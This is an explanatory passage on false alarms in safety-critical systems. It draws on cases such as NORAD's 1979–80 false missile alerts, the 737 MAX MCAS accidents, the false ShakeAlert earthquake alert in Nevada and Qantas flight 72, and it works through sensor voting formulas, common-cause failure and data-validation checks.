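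An analyst could use the same tree to estimate how much a check on messages would reduce false alerts. Suppose the check caught 999 of every 1,000 corrupted messages. If each fault corrupted only one message, the check would cut false alerts by a factor of 1,000. But a persistent fault might corrupt 1,000 messages before anyone repaired it, and if the check's errors were independent, the chance that at least one got through would be 63 percent. The check would therefore need to block the first corrupted message and also warn operators, so they could repair the fault.

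GAO reports that NORAD made three corrections. First, it added programs that trace a message through its preparation to make sure the output matches the input. Second, it installed a display in its command post showing what the other command posts were receiving, and its commander-in-chief now had to release every outgoing warning. Third, it replaced the blank warnings with standard communications test messages. The first two changes add the missing check, using both software and a person, and the third removes the dangerous format.

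Changing the format alone would not have been enough. GAO notes that in March 1980, NORAD was tracking four real missiles that Soviet forces had launched in a training exercise. If the component had been faulty that day, it could have inserted extra digits into a genuine message, and a harmless launch might have looked like a large attack. The line tests would not have caught this error, so preventing it would have required checking the message's content.

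None of the corrections depended on the component working, which mattered because nobody seems to have been entirely sure that it was at fault. The suspected part was an integrated circuit that cost 46 cents. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told President Carter that NORAD could not get it to fail again under tests, but a Senate report counted the alert of 6 June as a successful reproduction of the error. Both accounts may be right, since an intermittent fault can appear in a running system and not recur in a bench test.

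According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan has criticised defence officials for blaming 46-cent chips instead of the organisation that designed the system. The Pentagon also admitted to "faulty message design", but people mostly remembered the chip. The fault tree largely supports Sagan, because replacing the chip would have left a system in which the next faulty chip could cause another false alarm.

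This tree was easy to draw in 1981, but someone drawing it in 1979 would have had to think of the line tests, a maintenance routine that had nothing to do with detecting missiles. Fault trees show clearly how known causes combine, but an overlooked cause leaves no visible gap in the diagram.

### A correction before the cause was certain

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched nose-down without a command from its pilots. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) account reproduced on the independent site NTSB Reports, the aircraft was at 35,000 feet in smooth air and clear weather. It lost about 100 feet and diverted to Tampa. Eighteen passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, although Fortune's *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (2025) reported that nobody was hurt.

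*Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French investigation authority BEA, reports that the pitch-down lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. According to preliminary information in the notice, it probably happened while control was switching between two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which move the surfaces on the tail and wings that pitch and roll the aircraft.

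Four weeks later Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls need. Its alert to airlines, which The Air Current obtained, identified the weakness in one type of computer, the ELAC B, running software version L104. AeroMorning reported that earlier versions on the same hardware were unaffected. According to SIDC, Airbus reached its conclusion after engineers tested possible causes on a simulator connected to real aircraft computers and hydraulics and ruled out everything except a bit flipped by radiation.

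The solar part of this explanation is doubtful. Clive Dyer, a radiation specialist at the University of Surrey, says in *Struck by a cosmic ray* that solar radiation that day was unremarkable and far too weak to affect aircraft electronics. He suspects a cosmic ray from a distant exploding star. SIDC also finds this more plausible, because the sun was not producing a burst of energetic protons at the time.

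The radiation explanation as a whole also rests on elimination, which is only as reliable as the list of causes Airbus thought to test. The two official documents make weaker claims, and neither mentions radiation. The NTSB's account mentions only a concern with the ELAC's software design, as a possible contributing factor. *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), from the European aviation regulator EASA, describes an ELAC malfunction in similarly tentative terms. The NTSB had apparently not published a final report by October 2026.

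If Airbus is broadly right, the fault tree again has an AND gate, this time joining a flipped bit and software that lets the flip reach the elevators. One guess, from the mailing-list post, is that L104 introduced a new function whose critical data the developer forgot to protect. That would explain why the earlier version is immune.

Regulators acted on the software without waiting for the physical cause to be established. Airbus had warned airlines that, in the worst case, an uncommanded elevator movement could exceed what the aircraft's structure can bear. EASA repeated the warning and required airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight after 29 November. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) imposed the same requirement in the United States. About 6,000 aircraft were involved, according to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix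 A320 flight controls issue* (2025), and most had to return to the previous software. Fortune reported that about 1,000 older jets needed new hardware. SIDC says that fewer than 100 aircraft were still waiting for a fix by 1 December. EASA's directive of July 2026 keeps the ban on L104 but lets airlines install later approved computers.

The source of the particle still matters for estimating how often the fault could recur. Solar storms are rare, but each exposes many aircraft at once, and airlines could in principle keep aircraft on the ground until one passes. Cosmic rays arrive all the time and can't be forecast, so every flight would carry a small risk. On 11 November, before the recall, a solar storm raised radiation at cruising altitude to nearly ten times its normal level. SIDC mentions no second pitch-down, which weakly suggests that a particle has to hit a specific bit at a specific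 moment to cause one.

### Asking when a command would be unsafe

GAO lists five occasions between October 1979 and June 1980 when possible missile threats led senior US officers to hold a threat assessment conference. The faulty component caused only the two in June. In October a radar picked up an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit and reported a launch. In November simulated data from a test got into the live system. In March the Soviet Union launched real missiles for training, and one seemed to be heading for the United States. An FMEA that considered only broken parts would have covered two of the five.

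Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed STPA for accidents of this kind. The *STPA Handbook*, which she published with John Thomas in 2018, has the analyst begin by naming the losses to avoid and the hazards that lead to them. She then draws the system as a set of controllers, human and automatic, with the commands each one gives and the feedback it receives. For every command she considers four ways it could be unsafe:

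- The controller does not give it when it is needed.
- The controller gives it when it should not.
- It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It stops too soon or goes on too long.

Finally, she works out how each unsafe command could come about.

One of NORAD's commands is "send a missile warning", and applying the second item on the list to it gives "NORAD sends a warning when no missiles are attacking". An analyst looking for possible causes would examine everything that can put a warning on the line, including radars, test data and maintenance messages. She could object to the line tests without knowing that any chip would fail, because it is plainly a bad idea to send test messages that differ from a real attack warning by only a few digits.

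The method is attractive for preventing false alarms mainly because it treats wrong actions as seriously as missing ones. Leveson reports that an early use on the US missile defence system found so many ways to launch an interceptor inadvertently that deployment had to be delayed six months. She invented the method, so her assessment is not neutral, and the number of scenarios gives little indication of how likely each one is.

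STPA gives no failure rates, so an engineer needs a fault tree to show that a function stays within 0.29 spurious trips per million hours. The result of STPA also depends on the drawing, and an analyst who leaves the maintenance staff out of it will overlook the commands they give. In practice the methods complement one another. STPA suggests top events, FMEA supplies the failure modes and rates, and the fault tree combines the causes of each top event.

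### How MCAS passed its safety assessment

The choice of method makes no difference if a manufacturer decides early that a hazard is too mild to analyse closely, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX. The aircraft's new engines affected its handling at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), so Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail, and operated only in manual flight with the flaps up.

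In the first design, MCAS activated only when both the angle of attack and the load factor (the pull people feel in a tight turn) were high, and it could move the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees. Boeing later extended it to lower speeds, where the load factor would be near normal, so engineers dropped that condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The aircraft has an angle-of-attack vane on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time. In fault tree terms, the change replaced an AND gate with a single sensor, and a false trigger could now move the stabiliser about four times as far.

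As a result, Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found in its 2019 final report that a repair shop had miscalibrated the Lion Air aircraft's replacement vane, which read 21 degrees too high. On the Ethiopian aircraft, the left vane's reading jumped to about 75 degrees shortly after take-off, while the right vane's was about 15. Ethiopian investigators attributed the jump to an electrical fault and the US NTSB attributed it to a probable bird strike, but the effect on MCAS was the same.

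Each activation could move the stabiliser for more than nine seconds. The pilots could stop it with the trim switches on the control column, but if the reading was still high five seconds after they let go, MCAS started again. On the Lion Air flight this happened more than 20 times.

Boeing had classified an unwanted MCAS activation as "major". US guidance broadly allows a major failure up to once in 100,000 flight hours, against once in 10 million for a "hazardous" one and once in a billion for a "catastrophic" one. According to the Indonesian report, Boeing had to carry out an FMEA and a fault tree analysis only for the two higher classes, so MCAS did not have to undergo the analyses most likely to show that one bad vane could set it off.

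The classification depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would notice the movement and begin to respond within about three seconds, by pulling back on the column and trimming the nose up. If the movement continued, they could switch off the stabiliser's electric motor. Boeing tested this in a simulator, but the Indonesian investigators found that the tests never let the stabiliser travel the full 2.5 degrees.

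In its safety recommendations of September 2019, the NTSB also criticised the simulator tests for reproducing the stabiliser's movement but not the fault behind it. A vane that reads too high also sets off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and brings up warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The crews had to identify the runaway stabiliser amid these warnings. Boeing had some evidence that its assumption was too optimistic. The US House transportation committee reported in 2020 that one of the company's test pilots had needed more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic.

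An FMEA row for "vane reads 21 degrees too high" would have listed MCAS, the stick shaker and the false warnings together, because the same fault triggers all of them. STPA would have led the analyst to ask about a nose-down command far from a stall, and about a repeated one. This is hindsight after two accidents, and either analysis could still have failed if the analyst had kept the three-second assumption. But a severity rating is little more than a guess until someone has traced the fault through the whole cockpit, and Boeing used such a rating to decide how much tracing to do.

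Before the FAA let the 737 MAX fly again in November 2020, it required Boeing to limit MCAS to one activation for each high angle-of-attack reading and to make it compare the readings from the plane's two vanes. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees, MCAS does not activate.

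## Choosing how many sensors must agree

The modified MCAS acts only if the aircraft's two angle-of-attack vanes agree. Engineers call this kind of rule voting. In M-out-of-N voting, a system with N channels acts when at least M of them call for action, where a channel is a sensor and the wiring that brings its reading to the computer. On the pipeline whose valves should close at 48 bar, an engineer would usually consider four arrangements:

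- 1oo1: there is one transmitter, and the valves close when it reads 48 bar.
- 1oo2: there are two transmitters, and the valves close when either reads 48 bar.
- 2oo2: there are two transmitters, and the valves close only when both read 48 bar.
- 2oo3: there are three transmitters, and the valves close when any two read 48 bar.

Going from 1oo1 to 1oo2 makes a miss much less likely, because one stuck transmitter can no longer keep the valves open, but it also doubles the number of spurious trips. With 2oo2, one false reading does not cause a trip, but one stuck transmitter is enough to cause a miss. A 2oo3 arrangement tolerates one error of either kind.

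According to Ye, if M of the N channels must work in an emergency, N − M + 1 channels must stay quiet the rest of the time to avoid a spurious trip. Both numbers are two for 2oo3, but the rule is easy to get wrong in larger arrangements. In 2oo4, three channels must stay quiet. Ye points out that a technical report from the American automation society ISA gives an incorrect formula because it overlooks this.

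### Calculating both error rates

Ye derives the spurious trip rate (STR) by adapting a formula that safety engineers already use for dangerous failures:

STR = N! / ((M − 1)! × (N − M)!) × ((1 − β) × λS)^M × MDT^(M − 1) + β × λS

The matching formula for the probability of failure on demand (PFD), which Ye takes from a reliability textbook, is:

PFD = N! / ((M − 1)! × (N − M + 2)!) × ((1 − β) × λD × T)^(N − M + 1) + β × λD × T / 2

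The symbols have these meanings:

- N! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to N, and 0! is 1.
- λS is the rate at which one channel fails spuriously.
- λD is the rate at which one channel fails dangerously without anyone noticing.
- MDT, the mean down time, is the average time needed to repair a channel that has failed spuriously.
- T is the time between the tests that reveal hidden failures.
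- β is the beta factor, the fraction of a channel's failures assumed to strike all the channels together.

Ye sets β to zero in the first formula when M is 1, and in the second when M equals N, because one failed channel can already cause the error in those cases.

The 2oo3 case shows where the first formula comes from. Any of the three transmitters can fail first, at a combined rate of 3 × λS. The probability that one of the other two supplies the second vote before someone repairs the first is 2 × λS × MDT. Multiplying the two gives 6 × λS² × MDT, and the factor (1 − β)² removes the failures that are not independent. The last term, β × λS, adds the failures that affect all three at once.

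The second formula is simplest for a single transmitter. A hidden failure can begin at any time between two tests, so it lasts half the interval on average, and the probability of failure on demand is λD × T / 2.

Suppose each transmitter produces the same five false high readings per million hours as before, repairs take 24 hours, and the beta factor is 5 percent. Each transmitter also has one hidden dangerous failure per million hours, and technicians test it once a year.

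| Arrangement | Spurious trips per year | Average time between spurious trips | Probability of failure on demand | Emergencies missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | 0.044 | 23 years | 0.0044 | 1 in 230 |
| 1oo2 | 0.088 | 11 years | 0.00024 | 1 in 4,100 |
| 2oo2 | 0.0022 | 450 years | 0.0088 | 1 in 110 |
| 2oo3 | 0.0022 | 450 years | 0.00029 | 1 in 3,500 |

The 1oo2 arrangement has the best figures in the last two columns but the worst spurious trip rate in the table. The 2oo3 arrangement misses slightly more emergencies than 1oo2 but trips spuriously a fortieth as often, which usually justifies the price of a third transmitter.

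The 2oo3 rate for the transmitters is about 0.25 per million hours, which is within the allowance of 0.29 per function in the plant with 200 safety functions. But that leaves only 0.03 for the computer and the two valves. The valves' rate could easily be several times the allowance, and voting among transmitters can't reduce it.

Maintenance decisions also change these figures. If repairs took 30 days instead of 24 hours, the 2oo3 rate would rise to 0.35 per million hours and exceed the allowance. When a technician takes one of three transmitters out of service, someone has to decide how the computer counts it. If it counts as a vote to close the valves, the other two work as 1oo2, and one false reading will shut down the plant. If it counts as a vote to keep the valves open, the other two work as 2oo2, and one stuck transmitter will prevent a needed shutdown.

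Designers face a similar choice when the computer detects a dangerous fault in a channel, such as a dead signal. Some make the channel vote for a shutdown. Ye adds the rate of these detected faults to λS, so better fault detection can increase the spurious trip rate.

### Failures that strike several channels together

Common causes account for about 99 percent of the 2oo3 spurious trip rate in the example. They contribute 0.25 trips per million hours, while independent failures contribute 0.003. If the transmitters were independent, the plant would have a spurious trip about once in 32,000 years instead of once in 450. Requiring all three transmitters to agree would reduce the rate by only about 1 percent, because a cause that affects all three also satisfies that rule. It would also make the probability of failure on demand three times that of a single transmitter.

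The result therefore depends almost entirely on the beta factor, which is also the hardest input to estimate. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem et al., 2015), a report for the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, tried to measure it by reviewing about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. The review looked for equipment of the same type that had failed from the same root cause within a limited time.

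| Equipment | Hidden dangerous failures found | Share involved in a common-cause event | Beta factor in the 2013 handbook | New suggested beta factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 279 | 24% | 5% | 12% |
| Fire dampers | 44 | 52% | 5% | 20% |
| Gas detectors | 74 | 27% | 7% | 15% |
| Process transmitters | 112 | 29% | 6% | 15% |

The suggested factors are lower than the raw shares, presumably because a cause that disables three transmitters somewhere on an installation will not always disable three that vote together. The factors are still two to four times the handbook values, and Hauge and colleagues conclude that earlier predictions for redundant systems may have been too optimistic.

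With a beta factor of 15 percent, the 2oo3 transmitters would trip spuriously about once in 150 years, which is 2.6 times the plant's allowance. They would also miss about one emergency in 1,400. However, the SINTEF data cover hidden dangerous failures, and Ye notes that the beta factor for spurious failures may be different. The results also varied greatly between installations, some of which had no common-cause events for certain equipment. An engineer should probably treat 15 percent as a reason to test a design against a pessimistic value, not as a measured rate of shared false alarms.

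Hauge and colleagues group the causes of shared failures under design, environment, and operation and maintenance. Three transmitters of the same model may share a manufacturing defect. If they measure the pressure through one small pipe, ice in that pipe affects them all. A technician may also calibrate all three on the same morning with the same faulty gauge. Separate pipes, power supplies and cables reduce some of these risks, and calibrating the transmitters on different days with different gauges reduces others.

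The beta factor is also a crude model, since it assumes that a shared cause affects every channel. In November 2014, a Lufthansa Airbus A321 was climbing after take-off from Bilbao when two of its three angle-of-attack vanes froze at nearly the same angle. German investigators found that the flight computers rejected the third vane, which was working, because it disagreed with the other two. As the aircraft accelerated, its stall protection pushed the nose down, and it lost about 4,000 feet.

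### Five stations and an earthquake that did not happen

At 8:07 a.m. on 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert announced a magnitude 5.9 earthquake 14 miles east of Carson City, Nevada, but no earthquake had occurred. The system's automatic summary (ShakeAlert, 2025) included a forecast of moderate shaking in Carson City after about seven seconds and light shaking in Reno after about twelve. Phones sounded alerts as far away as San Francisco, where an earthquake of that size would probably have been too weak to feel.

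ShakeAlert uses voting so that a disturbance at one station, such as a passing lorry, should not trigger an alert. Its chief scientist, Jeff McGuire, explained in FOX 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website* (2025) that an alert requires data from at least four sensors, placed about 20 kilometres apart. In the false Nevada alert, five stations seemed to agree, one more than the minimum. Mullin, Swalwell and colleagues (2025), five members of Congress from California, wrote to the head of the USGS to ask why several stations would report shaking when there was none.

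According to the preliminary explanation USGS gave in January 2026, the communications fault between Reno and the data processing centres affected three of the five stations. The fourth had the faulty seismometer, and the fifth picked up the local noise. The fifth station was in a town, where such noise is common but rarely strong enough to matter.

The five votes therefore came from only three causes. If the communications fault had affected one station instead of three, there would have been three false readings, one short of the minimum. Because the fault produced three false readings by itself, one more from anywhere nearby was enough to complete the vote, so two independent errors could satisfy a rule that appeared to require four.

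The communications fault may have started at a single station. In The New York Times' *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* (2025), Christie Rowe, director of the Nevada Seismological Laboratory, said that preliminary findings pointed to a faulty power system there. Angie Lux of the Berkeley Seismology Lab said that the malfunctioning station had created the data transmission problems, and that ShakeAlert should have discarded the bad data but did not. The USGS does not mention the power system in its account.

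People on duty checked the data and removed the earthquake from the USGS website. McGuire described this as standard procedure, but it happens after the alert has gone out. Requiring a person to approve the alert first would have used up Carson City's seven seconds.

Waiting for more stations would have exposed the error, but it would also delay alerts for real earthquakes. When a real magnitude 5.7 earthquake struck 39 miles east of Carson City in December 2024, the final message used data from 31 stations, according to ShakeAlert (2024), while the false earthquake never had more than five. That message came more than 36 seconds after the real earthquake began and 20 seconds after the first message. USGS says it wants to prevent future false alerts while keeping detection extremely fast, so it can't simply require 31 stations.

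The New York Times reported that some Nevada stations were temporarily disconnected from ShakeAlert after the false alert. Disconnecting stations removes a source of false readings but also makes real earthquakes in the area harder to detect. On 13 April 2026, a real magnitude 5.7 earthquake struck Lyon County, the same county as the falsely reported earthquake. ECNS's *5.7 magnitude earthquake hits U.S. state Nevada* (2026) reported that the real earthquake triggered a ShakeAlert notification across the region.

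USGS had apparently not published a final analysis by October 2026. In a possibly related problem in March, its automatic detection system listed several earthquakes in northern and central California that had not happened. SFist's *Another Technical Glitch Caused False Earthquake Alerts to Go Out* (2026) reports that their listed magnitudes were 3.2 to 3.8 and that they did not set off loud phone alarms. No published finding connects them to the December fault.

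Lux called the December alert the system's first botched warning since 2019. She evidently did not count other kinds of error, because Cal OES attributes about 70 percent of false and missed alerts to events in one area off northern California. The agency's August 2026 plan also describes work relevant to the December fault, though not as a response to it. Cal OES is connecting many California stations to a state microwave network, which gives their data a second route to the processing centres. This could keep one communications fault from affecting several stations, provided the software can tell which route is carrying bad data. In Nevada, the state's seismological laboratory and USGS are still planning a ShakeAlert programme and will ask Congress to fund it, according to University of Nevada, Reno's *Earthquake early warning system coming to Nevada* (2026).

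### Sensors that work in different ways

Engineers can make shared errors less likely by using sensors that rely on different physical effects. On a pipeline, they might use a flow meter to confirm a pressure transmitter's reading. Three identical pressure transmitters on separate pipes can still share a design defect, but a flow meter is unlikely to have the same defect.

US missile warning practice requires confirmation from two physically different kinds of sensor, a rule officers call dual phenomenology. Satellites detect infrared radiation from a rocket's exhaust soon after launch. Ground radars detect the missile itself some minutes later, once it has risen above their horizon. Sunlight reflected from clouds can trigger a false detection by an infrared satellite, as it did in the Soviet false alarm of 1983, but it does not produce a radar echo. The old rocket body that registered on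 radar as a launch in October 1979 had no hot exhaust for a satellite to detect.

The earlier example of a system that decides every 10 seconds whether an attack is under way shows how much a second detector can help. With one detector and a false-alarm probability of one in a million, it produced about 3.2 false alarms a year, and only 0.3 percent of its alarms were true. Suppose the system has two such detectors and gives an alarm only if both report an attack in the same 10 seconds. Real attacks still come once a century, and both detectors always detect them.

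If the two detectors' errors are independent, the probability of a joint false alarm is one in a trillion per decision, or about one false alarm every 300,000 years, and more than 99.9 percent of alarms are true. But if 1 percent of each detector's false alarms come from a cause that also triggers the other, the probability rises to one in 100 million. The system then gives a false alarm about every 32 years, and only 24 percent of its alarms are true.

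| Share of false alarms common to both detectors | Joint false alarms | Alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|
| None | one in about 300,000 years | more than 99.9% |
| 0.3% | one a century | about 50% |
| 1% | one in 32 years | 24% |
| 15% | one in two years | 2% |

For even half the alarms to be true, the two detectors must share no more than about 0.3 percent of their false alarms, or 1 in 300. The designer could hardly show this by testing, because one detector produces 3.2 false alarms a year and would take about a century to produce 300. The designer therefore has to rely mainly on physics and on a search for connections between the two detectors.

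That search must continue beyond the sensors. In June 1980, a faulty component in a NORAD communications computer could add nonexistent missiles to a message regardless of what the satellites and radars reported. The two kinds of sensor were still useful because officers could check them directly and see that neither had detected missiles. Using different sensors also can't prevent people from misinterpreting a real event. Satellites and radars could both have correctly detected the Soviet training launches of March 1980 without showing whether the missiles were an attack.

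Requiring two kinds of evidence makes the system miss more attacks and respond more slowly. If each detector independently catches 99 percent of attacks, both will detect about 98 percent. The system also has to wait for the slower detector, and a missile from a nearby submarine may leave little time for that. An enemy who destroyed the radars could prevent confirmation, so officers need a rule for what to do when one kind of sensor is missing.

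Diversity is also hard to include in the formulas. Ye provides versions for channels with different failure rates, but they still end in β × λS, and it is unclear which channel's rate to use there. There is no general way to calculate how much a given design difference lowers the beta factor. The difficulty extends beyond sensors, since programs written by separate teams and AI models trained on similar data can also make the same mistakes.

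### Voting in nuclear plants

Nuclear reactors rely heavily on voting because a needless shutdown and a missed one both have serious consequences. Many US plants measure each important quantity, such as the pressure in the reactor's cooling system, with four channels and shut down when two of them show it past the limit. Federal design rules require that no single failure disable the protection system. They also generally require the system to keep its minimum redundancy when operators take a channel out of service.

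With the transmitters from the earlier example, 2oo4 would trip spuriously about 0.0022 times a year and have a probability of failure on demand of 0.00022. Both figures are close to those for 2oo3, because common causes account for most of the failures in both arrangements. The fourth channel is useful mainly during maintenance, when technicians can bypass one channel for testing and leave the other three working as 2oo3. One false reading still can't shut the reactor down, and one stuck transmitter still can't prevent a shutdown.

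Digital equipment made common causes a larger concern. If all four channels run the same program, one software defect can affect them all at once, even if their cables and power supplies are separate. Under a policy dating from 1993, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires applicants to examine such failures. If a failure could disable a safety function, the plant needs a different way to perform that function, one that the same defect is unlikely to affect. In 2023 the commissioners also allowed applicants to justify other approaches with risk estimates.

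In guidance from the late 2000s, the NRC's staff treated software defects that start safety equipment unnecessarily as a lesser concern than defects that keep it from acting, partly because operators notice spurious trips immediately. That is reasonable for a reactor shutdown, which drops the control rods and leaves the reactor safer, although it still needs cooling. It is less convincing for other protective actions. The 2021 revision of Branch Technical Position 7-19, the staff's guidance on digital common-cause failures, tells reviewers to consider spurious operation as well.

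The Westinghouse AP1000 reactor has valves that release pressure from the cooling system so that water can flow in by gravity during an accident. Opening the largest of them in normal operation would cause a major loss of coolant. Voting would not prevent this if all four channels ran the same defective program, because they could all signal the valves to open. Westinghouse therefore added a blocking device, which does not depend on the protection system's software, to prevent a software fault from opening these valves.

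## Writing software that does not turn bad data into a command

A false reading of 48 bar closes the pipeline's valves only if a program acts on it. Programmers therefore add checks that data must pass before it can trigger a command, and they also limit the command itself. Each check stops some kinds of bad data, but most also delay or discard some good data, which matters in a real emergency.

### Checks on incoming data

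The program can check a message before it looks at the reading inside. The usual tool is a cyclic redundancy check (CRC), a strong form of checksum. A 16-bit CRC lets through only about one in 65,000 randomly scrambled messages. But each rejected message leaves a gap in the data, so a line noisy enough to corrupt most messages can hide a real event. After the false alerts of June 1980, NORAD added CRCs from one end of its warning system to the other, according to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators. NORAD's spokesmen told the senators that its computers and communications equipment sent out false information perhaps two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records.

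A CRC doesn't detect that a message is old. If a stuck memory buffer sends yesterday's alarm again, the CRC will still match. Senders therefore number their messages, and the receiver rejects any message whose number repeats or is out of order. This fails if the sender keeps numbering messages while the reading inside them is frozen. It can also cause misses, because the receiver may reject good messages for a while after a sender restarts its count at zero.

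The software can then check whether the value is within an expected range. Many pressure transmitters report their reading as a current between 4 and 20 milliamps, so the software can distinguish a broken wire, which carries no current, from an empty pipe. A range check takes almost no time, but it cannot catch a wrong value that is plausible. It could have rejected the extreme reading from the Ethiopian Airlines vane, but probably not the smaller error from the Lion Air one. It also makes the system miss a real event if the reading goes beyond the range the programmer expected.

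A rate-of-change check rejects readings that move faster than the real quantity can. Suppose the pipeline's program takes ten readings a second and rejects any that differs from the last accepted one by more than 2 bar. A spike from 40 to 90 bar has no effect. But if a valve downstream slams shut and the pressure really jumps to 60 bar, the program rejects that reading too, and all the later ones, because it is still comparing them with 40. The programmer has to decide when the program should accept the new value. That decision is harder than it looks, and it was central to the Qantas accident described below.

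A program with several sensors can compare their readings. If three transmitters read 40, 40 and 90 bar, their average is about 57 bar, which would close the valves, but their median (the middle value) is 40. The median takes almost no time to compute, but it discards a correct reading when the other two sensors share an error, as happened with the frozen vanes on the Lufthansa A321. The programmer must also set a limit on how far a sensor may stray before the program rejects it, loose enough that ordinary noise doesn't disqualify healthy sensors but tight enough to catch drift.

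A persistence requirement makes the program wait until the condition has lasted for a set time. This works well against brief spikes, and the effect of the delay is easy to calculate. If the pressure is rising by 2 bar a second and the program waits one second, the valves start to close at 50 bar instead of 48. Any fault that lasts longer than the wait still triggers the action. A real high-pressure signal that keeps cutting out may never trigger it, because each interruption restarts the timer.

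### Limits on the command

Some bad data will pass every check, so designers also limit the damage a command can do. They can cap the size of the movement it causes, as Boeing did in MCAS. A cap also limits the response to a real emergency that needs a larger movement, and it fails if the system can repeat the command, as MCAS did on the Lion Air flight.

Another limit is to require separate steps to arm and execute a command. In many electricity networks, the control computer first selects a circuit breaker, and the substation equipment replies with the breaker it has selected. The computer sends the command to open it only after receiving this reply, and the selection expires if the command doesn't come soon. One corrupted message therefore cannot open a breaker. Airbags have traditionally used a similar arrangement, in which a second sensor has to detect hard deceleration before the firing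 circuit can work.

The extra step takes time and adds a part whose failure can block the action. It also gives little protection if both steps depend on the same data. For example, a program that has computed a false pressure of 48 bar will arm the valves and then close them.

### Test data in a live system

These checks catch only bad data that looks bad in some way. Data from a realistic test is in range, consistent and correctly formatted, because the people who designed the test wanted it to look real.

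On 9 November 1979, NORAD's displays falsely showed a Soviet attack with more than 200 missiles on their way from submarines. Software that simulated an attack was running on NORAD's 427M computers, which also handled real warnings, and its output got onto the live display. Press reports blamed someone for loading the wrong tape, which the National Security Archive calls a distortion. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. In a memoir that the Archive quotes, the former CIA director Robert Gates wrote that the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was a minute away from calling President Carter when Brzezinski learned that the alarm was false.

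In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) sent Brzezinski an account by Defence Secretary Harold Brown. According to Brown, officers noticed within a minute that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing, and they judged the warning false in less than six minutes. A short chronology, *November 9, 1979*, gives eight minutes, counting from the first test data to NORAD's formal assessment.

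A NORAD review board then spent four months trying to find out what had gone wrong. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported in a letter to the Air Force chief of staff that the board could not reproduce the exact failure of a device called the Message Generator Recorder, even in a final test in February. The board knew which data had reached the display, but not how it got there. Hartinger left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused the error.

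Brown had already told Carter that a repeat was impossible, because nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. Less than four months later, test data passed as real twice in two days without using that connection. Memos in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describe both incidents. On 5 March, the computer at a new radar site treated a simulated target as real. On 6 March, a ground station in Australia sent out test data as live because a switch was in the wrong position. One memo attributes this to the operator, and another to the order he received. No forces reacted either time. On 6 March, everyone involved had received 72 hours' notice and was on an open telephone line, so they recognised the error quickly.

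NORAD had once asked for a separate computer for testing but was refused the money, according to the National Security Archive. After the November alert, it got a $16 million test facility. GAO describes the facility as a functional equivalent of the 427M system, located in Colorado Springs, away from the live computers in Cheyenne Mountain. Hart and Goldwater add that it was "electrically and physically separated" from them. This was a sensible response to a fault that nobody could reproduce, because without a cable between the test computers and the live displays, test data can't reach the displays, whichever part or person failed in November.

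GAO concluded that this type of false alert should not recur, but separation has limits. The copy can gradually diverge from the live system, so that software passes its tests and then fails in service. Separation also does little about the March errors, which began at sensor sites. Engineers eventually have to test the real line from the real station. They usually mark such messages as tests, but then the program needs a rule for messages without a mark. A lost mark produces a false alarm if the program treats unmarked messages as real, or hides an attack if it treats them as tests. GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, a later review, found that NORAD's false events had not stopped, whatever their causes.

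### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth, was cruising at 37,000 feet when its nose suddenly dropped. The nose-down command lasted less than two seconds, but the drop threw almost everyone who was not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) reports that at least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously. A second, weaker pitch-down followed less than three minutes later.

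The aircraft had three air data units, which supplied the flight computers with angle of attack, airspeed, altitude and other quantities. Two minutes before the first pitch-down, one unit began to send brief false values, or spikes. The Bureau found that the unit's processor was probably attaching the value of one quantity to the label of another. The recorded spikes in angle of attack are consistent with altitude values being mislabeled in this way. The data format expresses altitude as a fraction of 131,072 feet and angle as a fraction of 180 degrees, so an altitude of 37,000 feet, which is 28.2 percent of its range, would be read as an angle of 50.8 degrees. The flight recorder shows angle-of-attack spikes of 50.6 degrees, when the true value was about 2 degrees.

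#### How the computers combined three values

For most quantities, the flight computers used the median of the three units. Angle of attack was different, because sensor 1 was on the left of the fuselage and sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right. When the aircraft slips sideways through the air, the two right-hand sensors can agree on a wrong value and outvote the left one. The computers therefore used the average of sensors 1 and 2, one from each side, and protected it in three ways:

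- They limited how fast the value they used could change.
- They compared all three sensors 25 times a second. If one differed too much from the median for more than a second, they rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
- If sensor 1 or 2 differed too much from the median, even briefly, they ignored both and held the last good value for 1.2 seconds.

Airbus chose 1.2 seconds because it considered this the longest the aircraft could rely on an old value while manoeuvring. For the same reason, the computers had to take one fresh sample before starting another hold. They accepted that sample without comparing the sensors or limiting the change.

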